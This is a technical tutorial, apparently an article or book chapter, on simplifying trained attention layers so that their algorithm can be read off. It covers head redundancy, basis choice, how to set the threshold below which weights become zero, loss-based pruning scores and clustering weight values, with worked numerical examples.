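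The exchange in the last row is specific to linear attention, and it affects how one describes a head. An attended token enters the calculation twice, once in the score and once in its contribution, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the hand-built regression layer, the score multiplies the query's input by an example's input, and the example contributes −0.1 times its output. Suppose instead that the score multiplies the query's input by the example's output, and the example contributes −0.1 times its input. On the data points (1, 2) and (2, 4), with the query at 3, this gives

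3 · 2 · (−0.1) + 3 · 4 · (−0.2) = −3

as before. Both products now have their only nonzero entry in the top right corner, where both had a zero before. One version seems to look for examples with similar inputs and copy their outputs, and the other seems to do something else, yet they are the same function.

The remedy is to compare polynomials. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that two single-layer linear-attention models compute the same function if and only if certain coefficients, calculated from their weights, agree. Multiplying out the layer equation to get the update rule gives these coefficients. The exchange was not a practical concern for the matrix-completion layer, because the fully exchanged version would need 360 heads and the model had one.

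### Removing surplus heads first

The main reason to remove heads before looking at individual entries is that heads can be mixed without changing the layer's output. Suppose one linear head has the QK product diag(1, 0) and the VP product P, and a second has diag(0, 1) and R. Two other heads, with QK products diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) and VP products (P + R)/2 and (P − R)/2, give the same total output. If P and R have their nonzero entries in different places, each new VP product has nonzero entries in both sets of places. With eight heads, any invertible eight-by-eight matrix of mixing coefficients gives another equivalent layer. With one head, the only such change is to multiply the QK product by a nonzero constant and divide the VP product by the same constant.

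Entries in surplus heads can also cancel each other. For example, three heads with the same VP product might have QK products with 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 in the same off-diagonal position. These sum to zero, so the layer has no such interaction. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the 0.4 and deletes the other two, which creates an interaction the layer didn't have. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already attends to the same token and does the same job.

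Lutz and colleagues progressively removed heads and tracked the validation loss. For a linear attention layer, a sufficient number of heads can also be calculated directly. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* writes each head's two matrices as long vectors, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and adds the resulting tables over all heads. The layer's output depends on the heads only through this sum, which is a 400-by-400 table when tokens have 20 numbers. As many heads as the table's rank are always enough, and a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds a matrix's singular values and their directions, produces such heads. These heads need not be sparse, because an SVD finds perpendicular components regardless of how many of their entries are zero.

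Training with more heads than the final algorithm needs may still help. In the same paper's experiments, models with several heads fitted data generated by a single linear-attention layer better than models with one head did.

To find what each head in a layer contributes, the researcher has to use the weights and run each head separately. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that no linear operation on the layer's summed output can recover one head's contribution without further information about the other heads.

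### What softmax and rotary positions change

Softmax makes heads easier to tell apart. Doubling the QK product sharpens the attention pattern, and halving the VP product doesn't undo that, so the sign and scale of each product matter. Tran, Vo and colleagues proved that softmax heads with distinct QK products cannot cancel one another on all inputs unless their VP products are zero. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) describes how heads with the same QK product can still be merged by adding their VP products.

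Near-duplicates of this kind occur during training. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) trained three-head softmax models to predict a token from three groups of earlier positions, each more influential than the next. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. The number of heads that look redundant therefore depends on when training stopped. With little training data, the models never reached the later stages.

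As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to all of one token's attention scores also leaves the softmax output unchanged, because the constant cancels when softmax divides by the sum. Some models give every token a coordinate that always equals 1, in place of a bias term. The QK column that multiplies this coordinate in the attended tokens adds the same amount to all of a token's scores. It can therefore contain large entries that have no effect, so one should set it to zero before choosing a threshold.

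These symmetries also depend on how the model encodes word order. Older models add a position signal to each token before attention, which leaves all the symmetries in place. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K that varies with the distance between two tokens, so a head no longer has a single QK product.

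*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out which choices of M still leave a head's output unchanged under the rotary scheme. The scheme groups the head's coordinates into pairs, and M may only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head of width 64, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The paper's formula also suggests inspecting two fixed matrices per pair instead of the single query-key product. One is multiplied by the cosine of the rotation angle and the other by the sine, which gives 64 matrices to read for the same head. The VP product is unaffected.

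### Sparsity depends on the basis

The products themselves can look dense because of the coordinates used to represent the tokens. In the hand-built regression layer, the QK product is diag(1, 0), so the score depends only on the inputs. Suppose the model first replaced each token (x, y) with ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2). Producing the same scores would then require a QK product whose four entries are all 0.5, which no threshold can simplify.

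The matrix-completion model avoided this problem because it had no embedding, the learned step that turns tokens into the model's internal coordinates. Its tokens were the raw rows of the matrix, and the training loss was defined using the last two columns, so the division between the first 18 columns and the last two had a fixed meaning.

The rest of the pattern comes from the training data. With the published recipe, rotating the first 18 columns leaves the distribution of the training matrices unchanged, so the task has no preferred axes within that block. Training found multiples of the identity, which are the only matrices that act the same along all axes. Rotating the 18 columns would leave such a block unchanged. If the columns were correlated, a good solution could depend on the correlations and be diagonal only along the axes of those correlations.

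Researchers can similarly use the layout to decide where to look when prompts are built from blocks, like those in the dynamical-system models of von Oswald and colleagues. Knowing how positions are encoded also makes some matrices easy to read. Yüksel and colleagues show that if every position has its own coordinate, a head that copies from three tokens back needs a QK product with a single shifted diagonal. Elhage and colleagues describe the equivalent for position signals made of sines and cosines, where the product rotates pairs of coordinates.

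The linear operations in a language model's layers don't favour any particular axes for its learned embedding. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the internal coordinates, along with all the matrices that use them, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. They avoid depending on these arbitrary axes by multiplying the embedding back into the products of the weight matrices, which gives a table of interactions between tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has around 2.5 billion entries.

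*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends comparing training runs by standardising each layer's internal states and then finding the rotation that best aligns one run with another. This alignment doesn't make either model sparse.

Normalisation layers restrict these rotations. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers, divides them by their spread, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Because the mean is subtracted along one particular direction, a rotation has to leave that direction unchanged. Unequal gains also tie the model to particular axes, but they can be folded into the weights that follow. This folding should be done before thresholding, because a weight of 0.01 behind a gain of 50 acts like a weight of 0.5.

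The division by the spread remains, and it depends on the input, so a linear-attention layer with normalisation no longer computes a polynomial. If normalisation acts directly on the attention output, as in the block that Tran, Vo and colleagues analyse, the division also removes the overall scale of the VP products, which makes that scale arbitrary.

### When the matrix is not sparse

Singular values and rank don't change when the coordinates rotate, so they can reveal structure that thresholding misses. If a few singular values are large and the rest are near zero, the head uses only a few directions. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, the matrix preserves relative lengths within those directions, like a rotation or a projection. Low rank is informative only when it is below the maximum the architecture allows. In the restricted matrix-completion model, for example, the narrow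 query and key matrices guaranteed a low rank, so the evidence for a random projection had to come from other properties.

A random matrix of the same shape is the natural comparison, since random matrices have regularities too. In a 20-by-20 matrix of independent random entries, the singular values range from near zero to about nine times the typical entry size, so roughly equal singular values would be a clear sign of learning.

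Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues in the same way to look for copying, in which attending to a token raises the model's prediction of that token. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In a one-layer language model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggested copying. They did not treat this as proof, because a head's matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the predictions of some tokens the head attends to.

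### Searching for a sparse basis

If the given coordinates are unhelpful, one can search for better ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a pretrained weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that computes one number from some of the input coordinates and writes it to some of the output coordinates.

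The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries and minimises the difference between the outputs of W and AB on sample data. Finding the optimum is intractable, so the solver alternates between the two factors. It fits one by least squares while holding the other fixed, keeps only the largest entries, and repeats. Finally, it freezes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits the values in one factor.

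The team first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, the output matrix of a layer that processes each token separately. With 16,384 tokens of sample text, a replacement with half as many nonzero numbers as the original increased the model's prediction loss by 0.0009, and one with a quarter as many increased it by 0.0083. Transcoders, which are sparse replacement networks trained for the same purpose, needed about two million tokens to reach a similar loss. On four language tasks, the decomposition also preserved the model's behaviour with fewer connections than the trained alternatives did.

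Replacing all 48 attention and per-token matrices at once was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45, but it was only partway through its planned training. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's own pretraining, and the sparse model used 2.9 billion.

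To check that sparsity was responsible for the smaller circuits, Yan and colleagues tried two exact but dense factorisations, an SVD and one based on a random rotation. Both needed more connections to have the same effect on the tasks. This result follows partly from measuring circuit size by counting connections, since every component of a dense factorisation connects to nearly all coordinates.

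The sparse units also have many connections. In the single-matrix experiment, the budget of half the original entries gives an average of 1,536 connections per unit, out of a possible 3,840. The units are easier to isolate and test than to read as a formula.

When applied to attention, the method also works with factors rather than products. It looks for sparse connections to a head's internal query coordinates, which are arbitrary, as the rotation example showed. Yan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by multiplying the outputs of query units by those of key units, which gives a table of interactions that doesn't depend on those coordinates. In one head they selected this way, removing a single query unit changed one attention probability by 0.775.

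The decomposition does not change the coordinates outside the matrix, so it cannot simplify the two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 0.5. Factoring that matrix into a column times a row still leaves four nonzero numbers, and only undoing the original change of coordinates would reveal the single nonzero entry. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom between W_V and W_P for nearly the opposite purpose. It looks for rotations that suppress unusually large numbers, because evenly sized weights are easier to store at low precision.

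The sparse factors are not unique, a problem that also affects models trained with a sparsity penalty. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can change with the sample data, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. For example, with a quarter of the original entries, their variant that uses no sample data reproduced the weights more accurately than the standard version (a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415) but preserved the model's predictions less well.

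## Setting the threshold below which weights become zero

After forming the products and choosing a basis, the researcher sets the threshold τ. Lutz and colleagues set it to 1.5 times each matrix's mean magnitude, which worked for their matrices. On other matrices, the same rule can keep noise, delete real coefficients or set every entry to zero, and short calculations show when.

### The mean-magnitude rule

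The general rule sets the threshold τ to c times the mean magnitude of the matrix's entries, with c = 1.5 here. Multiplying the whole matrix by ten multiplies τ by ten, so the same entries become zero. This matters for linear attention, where the scale of each product is arbitrary.

Consider a 20-by-20 matrix like the QK product of the matrix-completion model, with 18 diagonal entries of size a and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in the other 382 places. Gaussian noise has an average magnitude of 0.798s, so the mean over the whole matrix is

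(18a + 382 · 0.798s) / 400 = 0.045a + 0.762s

and τ is 1.5 times that, or 0.0675a + 1.14s.

| Noise s | Threshold τ | τ in standard deviations of the noise | Noise entries expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02a | 0.090a | 4.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.05a | 0.125a | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.1a | 0.182a | 1.8 | 26 |

On average, fewer than one noise entry survives when s is below about 0.036a. At s = 0.1a, the simplified matrix has more false entries than true ones. But the largest of the 382 noise entries is typically around 0.31a, so any threshold between 0.31a and a would separate the noise from the true entries perfectly. The rule sets τ below this gap because τ rises by only 1.14 for each unit of s, while the largest noise entry rises by about 3.1.

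### When the rule fails

In a matrix of pure Gaussian noise, τ is 1.2 standard deviations and 23% of the entries exceed it in magnitude. That is about 93 entries in a 20-by-20 matrix, five times as many as in the real product. The percentage is the same for any s, so even a head that has learned nothing has many entries above the threshold, and their number is not evidence of structure.

Noise entries that survive the threshold can be identified by comparing their positions across training runs. If the noise is independent between runs, about 21 of the 400 entries survive in both of two runs, five in all of three, and practically none in all of ten. This comparison doesn't require aligning signs or scales, since the rule ignores both. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports the same contrast in a toy network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions.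 Across two runs, the weights in the intended circuit were all clearly positive, while the others were independent.

The rule also does badly on very sparse matrices. The hand-built VP product for regression on ten-number inputs has one nonzero entry out of 121. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2% of that entry, τ is 1.8 times the noise's standard deviation, and eight or nine noise entries are not set to zero. The matching QK product, with ten real entries and the same relative noise, would keep no noise entries.

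Dense matrices have the opposite problem. If a fraction f of the entries have magnitude m and the rest are zero, the mean magnitude is fm and τ is 1.5fm. When f is above two thirds, τ exceeds m and the rule sets every entry to zero. This happens to any matrix that averages all its inputs, such as the two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 0.5. The rule can also damage small matrices that are already sparse. For diag(2, 1), the mean magnitude is 0.75 and τ is 1.125, so the 1 becomes zero.

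Finally, the rule deletes small but genuine coefficients. In the 20-by-20 example without noise, it deletes those below about 7% of the main coefficient, and noise of 0.02a raises this limit to 9%. Averaging before thresholding can preserve such a coefficient if it appears in many entries. Suppose a second diagonal has 16 entries of 0.05a, each with noise of 0.02a. A single entry is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero, but the average of all 16 is ten.

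No value of c avoids all these problems. With c = 4, a 20-by-20 matrix of pure noise would keep about half an entry on average. But the rule would zero out every entry of any matrix in which more than a quarter of the entries share one magnitude and the rest are zero. In the example, it would also delete real coefficients up to 18% as large as the main one.

### Other ways to choose the threshold

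Researchers who compress neural networks use similar rules with smaller multiples. Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary weight networks*, restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale α, and set the threshold at 0.7 times the mean magnitude. They wanted the ternary matrix to be as close as possible to the original in squared distance. For a given threshold, the best α is the average magnitude of the surviving entries, and the best threshold is the one that maximises

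(sum of surviving magnitudes)² / (number of survivors)

The optimal threshold is 2/3 of the mean weight magnitude if the weights are uniformly distributed, and about 0.75 times the mean magnitude if they are normally distributed. A rule of thumb between the two is 0.7 times the mean magnitude.

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes BitNet b1.58, which divides each weight matrix by the mean magnitude of its entries and rounds the results to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. Weights with a magnitude below half the mean therefore become zero. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) applies the same rounding to existing language models. Both methods train the network with the rounded weights in use, so the remaining weights can adapt to a poorly chosen threshold. They can't adapt when a researcher applies a threshold to a finished model just to read it.

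Other rules don't use the mean. *Trained Ternary Quantization* (2016) sets the threshold at 5% of the largest magnitude in some experiments and chooses it to give a fixed percentage of zeros in others. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2025) computes an effective number of entries, (sum of magnitudes)² / (sum of squares), and keeps that many of the largest-magnitude entries.

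The table shows these rules applied to the 20-by-20 example. All the rules keep the 18 real entries, so they differ only in how much noise they keep.

| Rule | Noise entries kept at s = 0.02a | At s = 0.1a | Share kept of a pure-noise matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × mean magnitude | 0 | 26 | 23% |
| 0.7 × mean magnitude | 13 | 151 | 58% |
| 0.5 × mean magnitude | 50 | 208 | 69% |
| 5% of the largest magnitude | 5 | 236 | 88% |
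| Effective number of entries | 14 | 90 | 64% |
| Largest 10% of entries | 22 | 22 | 10% |
| Exact ternary optimum | 0 | 0 | 54% |

The smaller multiples are unsuitable for reading this matrix. A fixed percentage works only if one already knows what share of the entries is real, which is 4.5% here. The effective number works for dense matrices, where the mean-magnitude rule fails. If all nonzero entries have the same magnitude, it equals the number of those entries, whether they fill 5% of the matrix or all of it. With noise, it keeps too many entries, but this is less of a problem for its intended purpose of preserving accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied the number of entries kept from half to twice the effective number and found that accuracy generally began to fall when they kept fewer than the effective number.

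The last row comes from maximising Li and colleagues' formula directly. They avoided this because it can be slow in a large network, but with 400 entries one can sort the magnitudes and try every cut. In the example, this method keeps an extra entry only if it is larger than about 0.49a, and it makes the right cut until the noise reaches about 0.17a. However, it also deletes real coefficients of up to half the size of the main one, because the formula assumes that all nonzero entries share one magnitude.

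The simplest method is to sort the magnitudes and look for a gap. With s = 0.1a, the gap between 0.31a and a would be obvious in a histogram. Unlike a formula, a histogram can also show that there is no gap, in which case any threshold is arbitrary.

### One threshold per matrix or one for the whole model

When reading an algorithm from the weights, a separate threshold for each matrix is generally better than a global one. As Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, rescaling a layer's weights changes how weights rank by magnitude, even when the network's function stays the same. Because the scales in linear attention are arbitrary, a global threshold might delete an entire VP product that the model needs. Scales can also differ for good reasons. The matrix-completion model's step sizes grow from layer to layer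 to compensate for the shrinking data, so a global threshold would be stricter in the early layers.

The argument for a global threshold comes from research on compression. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) uses one so that layers can reach different levels of sparsity without anyone specifying a target for each. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports that at very high sparsity, a global threshold can remove whole layers, while removing the same percentage of weights from every layer pushes the smallest layer towards collapse first.

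*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squared weights still surviving in its layer, then applies one global threshold to the scores. Rescaling a layer doesn't change its scores, and the last surviving weight in any layer always has a score of 1.

A global comparison is still useful for finding heads that do almost nothing, because a relative threshold would keep 23% of such a head's noise. In linear attention, the researcher can fix the scale of every head and then compare the VP products across the model. If the inputs to the heads are of similar size, any head with a negligible VP product can be removed entirely. The researcher then sets a separate threshold for each remaining matrix.

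### Reading a threshold sweep

All these rules use only the weights. A sweep also tests how deleting weights affects the model. The researcher raises τ from zero in small steps, runs the reduced model on new data at each step, and plots how far its predictions have moved from the trained model's. Lutz and colleagues made a similar comparison for sparsified weights and marked the trained model's own squared error for reference.

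If the matrix has a clean structure, the curve rises while τ passes through the noise, stays flat across the gap, and jumps when τ reaches the real coefficients. In the 20-by-20 example, the flat stretch runs from about 0.06a to a when s = 0.02a, and from 0.31a to a when s = 0.1a. A threshold well inside the flat stretch is best, since its exact value then doesn't matter. Two flat stretches with a step between them suggest two groups of coefficients of different sizes. If the curve climbs steadily from the start, the matrix probably has no sparse structure in this basis.

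The height of the flat stretch matters as much as its existence, because many small entries can have a large effect together. At s = 0.1a, the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.9a, so in some direction the noise scales a vector almost as much as the real coefficients do. Deleting the noise could therefore change the predictions considerably. If the height is well above zero, the deleted entries were affecting the predictions, and the reduced model is a simplification of the trained one.

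The trained model's own error is a useful but lenient standard. If the deletions change the predictions by less than that error, they hardly affect performance, but the deleted entries were not necessarily random, since the model could be using them for a correction that is small on typical data. It therefore helps to repeat the sweep on unusual inputs, such as matrices with large norms. One should also sweep the threshold for each weight matrix separately before changing them all together, because later layers can amplify or cancel the effect of an earlier deletion.

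### Scores based on the loss

A sweep tests many deletions at once, but it still deletes weights in order of magnitude. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by saliency, which is how much the training error would increase without them. Removing every weight in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated saliency from the curvature of the error.

At the end of training, the error is near a minimum and its slope is close to zero. Changing a weight by δ then increases the error by about hδ²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. Deleting a weight of size u means δ = −u, so its saliency is

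hu²/2

A weight of 0.1 with h = 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with h = 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05, so ranking them by magnitude would put them in the wrong order.

The estimate assumes that training has converged, that the error is nearly quadratic, and that the effects of several deletions add up. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted increase in error agreed well with the actual increase for about the first 800 deletions. Deleting parameters by saliency increased the error much less than deleting them by magnitude.

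Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to adding up the effects of separate deletions, because weights often compensate for one another. Suppose two inputs are always equal and each has a weight of 0.5. Deleting one weight does harm, but raising the other to 1 undoes it. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix of second derivatives, H. It scores a weight of value u by u²/(2d), where d is that weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹, and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion.

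They demonstrated the difference on a nine-weight network for XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Deleting either the smallest weight or the weight with the lowest *Optimal Brain Damage* score left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. Their method removed a different weight and restored zero error without retraining. On a benchmark based on logical rules, it cut a network from 58 weights to 14. They noted that one could recover the rules from the pruned network, so they already saw sparsification as a way to read an algorithm.

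Berman and colleagues connect magnitude and curvature by using Fisher information to measure how far deleting a weight moves the model's output distribution. Fisher information measures how sensitive that distribution is to each weight. In the simplest approximation, the distance is √I · |u|, where I is the weight's Fisher information. This gives the same ranking as hu²/2 with I in place of h. It also removes the rescaling problem, because if a weight doubles and the network compensates elsewhere, I falls by a factor of four and the score stays the same. This family of scores outperformed magnitude in all four combinations of two image datasets and two architectures, while Fisher information alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four.

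In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the magnitude of weights with their importance by removing individual weights from image classifiers. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal changed accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance. Removing one weight from a large classifier rarely changes many predictions, so the importance ranking is probably noisy and the true overlap may be higher. They also removed groups of weights and retrained. The damage that retraining could not repair came from removing weights in a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. The very largest weights therefore mattered, but among smaller weights, size was a poor guide to importance.

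### Interference weights in a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against relying on magnitude. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must share directions (superposition). Any weight that connects two features therefore also affects others that share their directions. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

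The trained model was a one-layer softmax transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaced its per-token layer. Multiplying out the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. The expanded model reproduces the original exactly once a correction for the transcoder's error is added.

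They then measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of an output token, it is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. Like saliency, this is a squared weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. With s = 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.001 has an effectiveness of 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.031. The smaller weight has about 16 times the effect.

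A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss after removing it. Harmful weights have negative helpfulness because the model predicts better without them.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place.

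Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at all magnitudes. Magnitude was a good guide for one feature for Chinese text, where the largest weights were helpful and corresponded to plausible Chinese characters and punctuation. For a feature that detects line breaks, however, the largest positive weights came from token positions, and position signals arriving through attention nearly cancelled them. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens made the feature selective.

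Effectiveness was a better guide, but it did not completely separate the two groups. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. There was also no gap in effectiveness at which to set the threshold. For "IN", effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude without splitting into two groups.

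Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the test loss by only 0.01, from 3.38 to 3.39, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Removing weights by magnitude increased the loss much more at every level of sparsity. Still, the remaining 15% amounts to about 50 million weights, far more than the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The largest 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the largest 13.6% accounted for 99%.

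Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score would not help much and that the basis is the more likely obstacle. The estimates from single weights also leave out interactions between deletions. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might contain a different amount of interference.

### What this means for small models

The unrestricted matrix-completion model is unlikely to develop this kind of interference. Its tokens have 20 coordinates, each with its own axis, and its query and key matrices have 20 columns, so the QK product can be any 20-by-20 matrix. Training can therefore adjust one entry without changing the others. The language model, in contrast, passes thousands of tokens and features through 256 dimensions.

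In the version with only five query and key columns, the bottleneck makes it hard to separate diagonal entries from off-diagonal ones by size. In a random projection of 18 coordinates onto five dimensions, the diagonal entries average 0.28 and the off-diagonal ones have a typical size of 0.10, but the two groups overlap considerably. The 1.5 rule would keep roughly a quarter of the 306 off-diagonal entries and probably delete one or two diagonal ones. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in which the real and interference weights also overlapped in size, and remarked that things would be much easier if small weights could be ignored.

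Even without a bottleneck, magnitude is a fair criterion only if the coordinates have similar sizes, since a small weight on large coordinates can have a large effect, as can a small weight behind a large normalisation gain. Multiplying each entry of the QK product by the typical sizes of the two coordinates it connects corrects for differences in coordinate size. In the matrix-completion data, the first 18 columns have the same variance, so the first layer needs no correction within that block.

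In a small model, researchers can also measure the importance of each entry directly. A model with four layers and two 20-by-20 products per layer has 3,200 entries, so they can delete each one in turn and record the effect on new data. A small entry with a large effect is a reason to lower the threshold. It also helps to delete whole diagonals or blocks, because a small coefficient repeated in many places may have no visible effect when only one copy is deleted.

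The change in the model's predictions is a better measure for setting the threshold than the change in its loss. A weight that raises the loss is still part of what the model computes, and deleting it can produce a reduced model that is more accurate than the original but a worse description of it.

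## Deciding how many distinct values to keep

After thresholding, the remaining entries of a matrix still differ slightly. Entries of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51 could be three noisy copies of one coefficient or three separate coefficients. The researcher merges entries into a smaller set of distinct values by clustering them, averaging over known blocks, or rounding to a grid. Keeping too many values leaves training noise in the update rule, but merging coefficients that are separate can turn the rule into a different algorithm.

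### Clustering the values

One-dimensional k-means divides a list of numbers into k groups and replaces each number with its group's mean. It chooses the groups that minimise the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a small VP product has these ten entries after thresholding, with their signs reversed for readability:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.93, 0.97

With two levels, the best grouping separates the zeros from the rest. The six nonzero entries have a mean of 0.65, and the squared error is

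0.17² + 0.15² + 0.14² + 0.14² + 0.28² + 0.32² = 0.2714

With three levels, the means are 0, 0.50 and 0.95, and the error is

0.02² + 0² + 0.01² + 0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0014

| Number of levels | Levels | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.2854 |
| 2 | 0, 0.65 | 0.2714 |
| 3 | 0, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 0, 0.50, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | every distinct value | 0 |

Adding levels always reduces the error until every distinct value has its own level, so the size of each reduction matters. Splitting a large sample of pure Gaussian noise in two at its mean reduces even its squared error by 64%, a factor of 2.75. In the example, going from two levels to three reduces the error by a factor of 194, so the two groups are real. Going from three to four reduces it by a factor of only 2.3, which noise could explain.

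Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, review algorithms that find the best grouping exactly. The problem is intractable in two or more dimensions, but in one dimension each group is an unbroken stretch of the sorted list. The best division of the first m numbers into i groups is therefore a last group plus the best division of the numbers before it into i − 1 groups. An algorithm can build up the answer from shorter lists, and one run gives the error for every number of levels up to the chosen maximum. The more familiar Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates between assigning numbers to the nearest mean and recomputing the means, can stop at a worse grouping, and there is no reason to risk that with only a few hundred weights.

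Grønlund and colleagues also describe a version that adds a fixed penalty for each group instead of setting k in advance. In the example, any penalty between 0.0008 and 0.27 gives three levels. A range this wide is reassuring, like a long flat stretch in a threshold sweep, because the result doesn't depend on the exact setting.

Zero should stay fixed as a level. If k-means runs on a matrix that still contains noise, its lowest level might be 0.003 instead of zero, and the simplified matrix would then connect every coordinate to every other.

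K-means also treats all entries as equally important, though some may matter more than others. In the matrix-completion model, the VP product has 18 diagonal entries of one size and two that are 1.9 times as large. Replacing both sizes with their average would give a squared error of only 6% of the entries' total squared size. But the two larger entries write to the columns that contain the answer, and the updates to those columns would become 43% smaller. The exact algorithms accept a separate importance for each entry, so the researcher can use a loss-based score such as saliency.

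### Averaging over blocks and rounding to a grid

If the layout of the tokens is known, the researcher can replace the entries on each block's diagonal with their average. The layout then determines the number of levels, and averaging 18 entries with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of about four. This assumes that the entries on each diagonal are equal apart from noise. If a diagonal rises smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6, averaging flattens it to 0.5, while k-means would cut it into arbitrary steps. Plotting the entries by position before merging any would reveal the slope.

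Rounding to a grid is common in symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit data. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) describes a program that rounds the constants in a formula to zero, integers or simple fractions. For a formula with three constants, the program generates three candidates by rounding the one, two or three constants closest to integers. It then discards every candidate that is both less accurate and more complex than another formula.

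The scale of the products in linear attention is arbitrary, so a grid is meaningful only once that scale is fixed. Dividing the example by 0.5 gives levels of 1 and 1.9. Rounding 1.9 to 2 would be a mistake in the matrix-completion model. On matrices with the reference norm, a step-size constant of 1.9 shrinks the strongest component of C by multiplying it by −0.9 in one layer, while a constant of 2 would multiply it by −1 and leave its magnitude unchanged.

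### Prediction error and description length

The most direct criterion is to keep the fewest levels at which the reduced model still predicts almost as well as the trained one. Lutz and colleagues chose their numbers of levels this way. The result depends on how much extra error the researcher accepts and on which inputs they test.

Description length replaces that tolerance with a count of bits. The version that *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls crude two-part MDL adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. In the notation of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the total is

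L(θ) − log Q_θ(data)

where L(θ) is the length of the model's description and Q_θ is the probability it assigns to the data. When choosing levels, the "data" can be the trained weights themselves. The first part then covers the levels and their positions, and the second covers the residual errors.

For the ten weights, suppose each nonzero level takes 8 bits to store and each entry needs log₂ k bits to identify which of the k levels it uses. If the entries in a group differ, each one also needs a correction, recorded in hundredths, with enough bits to cover the largest correction.

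| Number of levels | Bits for levels | Bits for positions | Bits for residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 36 | 54 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 46 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 9 | 53 |
| 6 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 66 |

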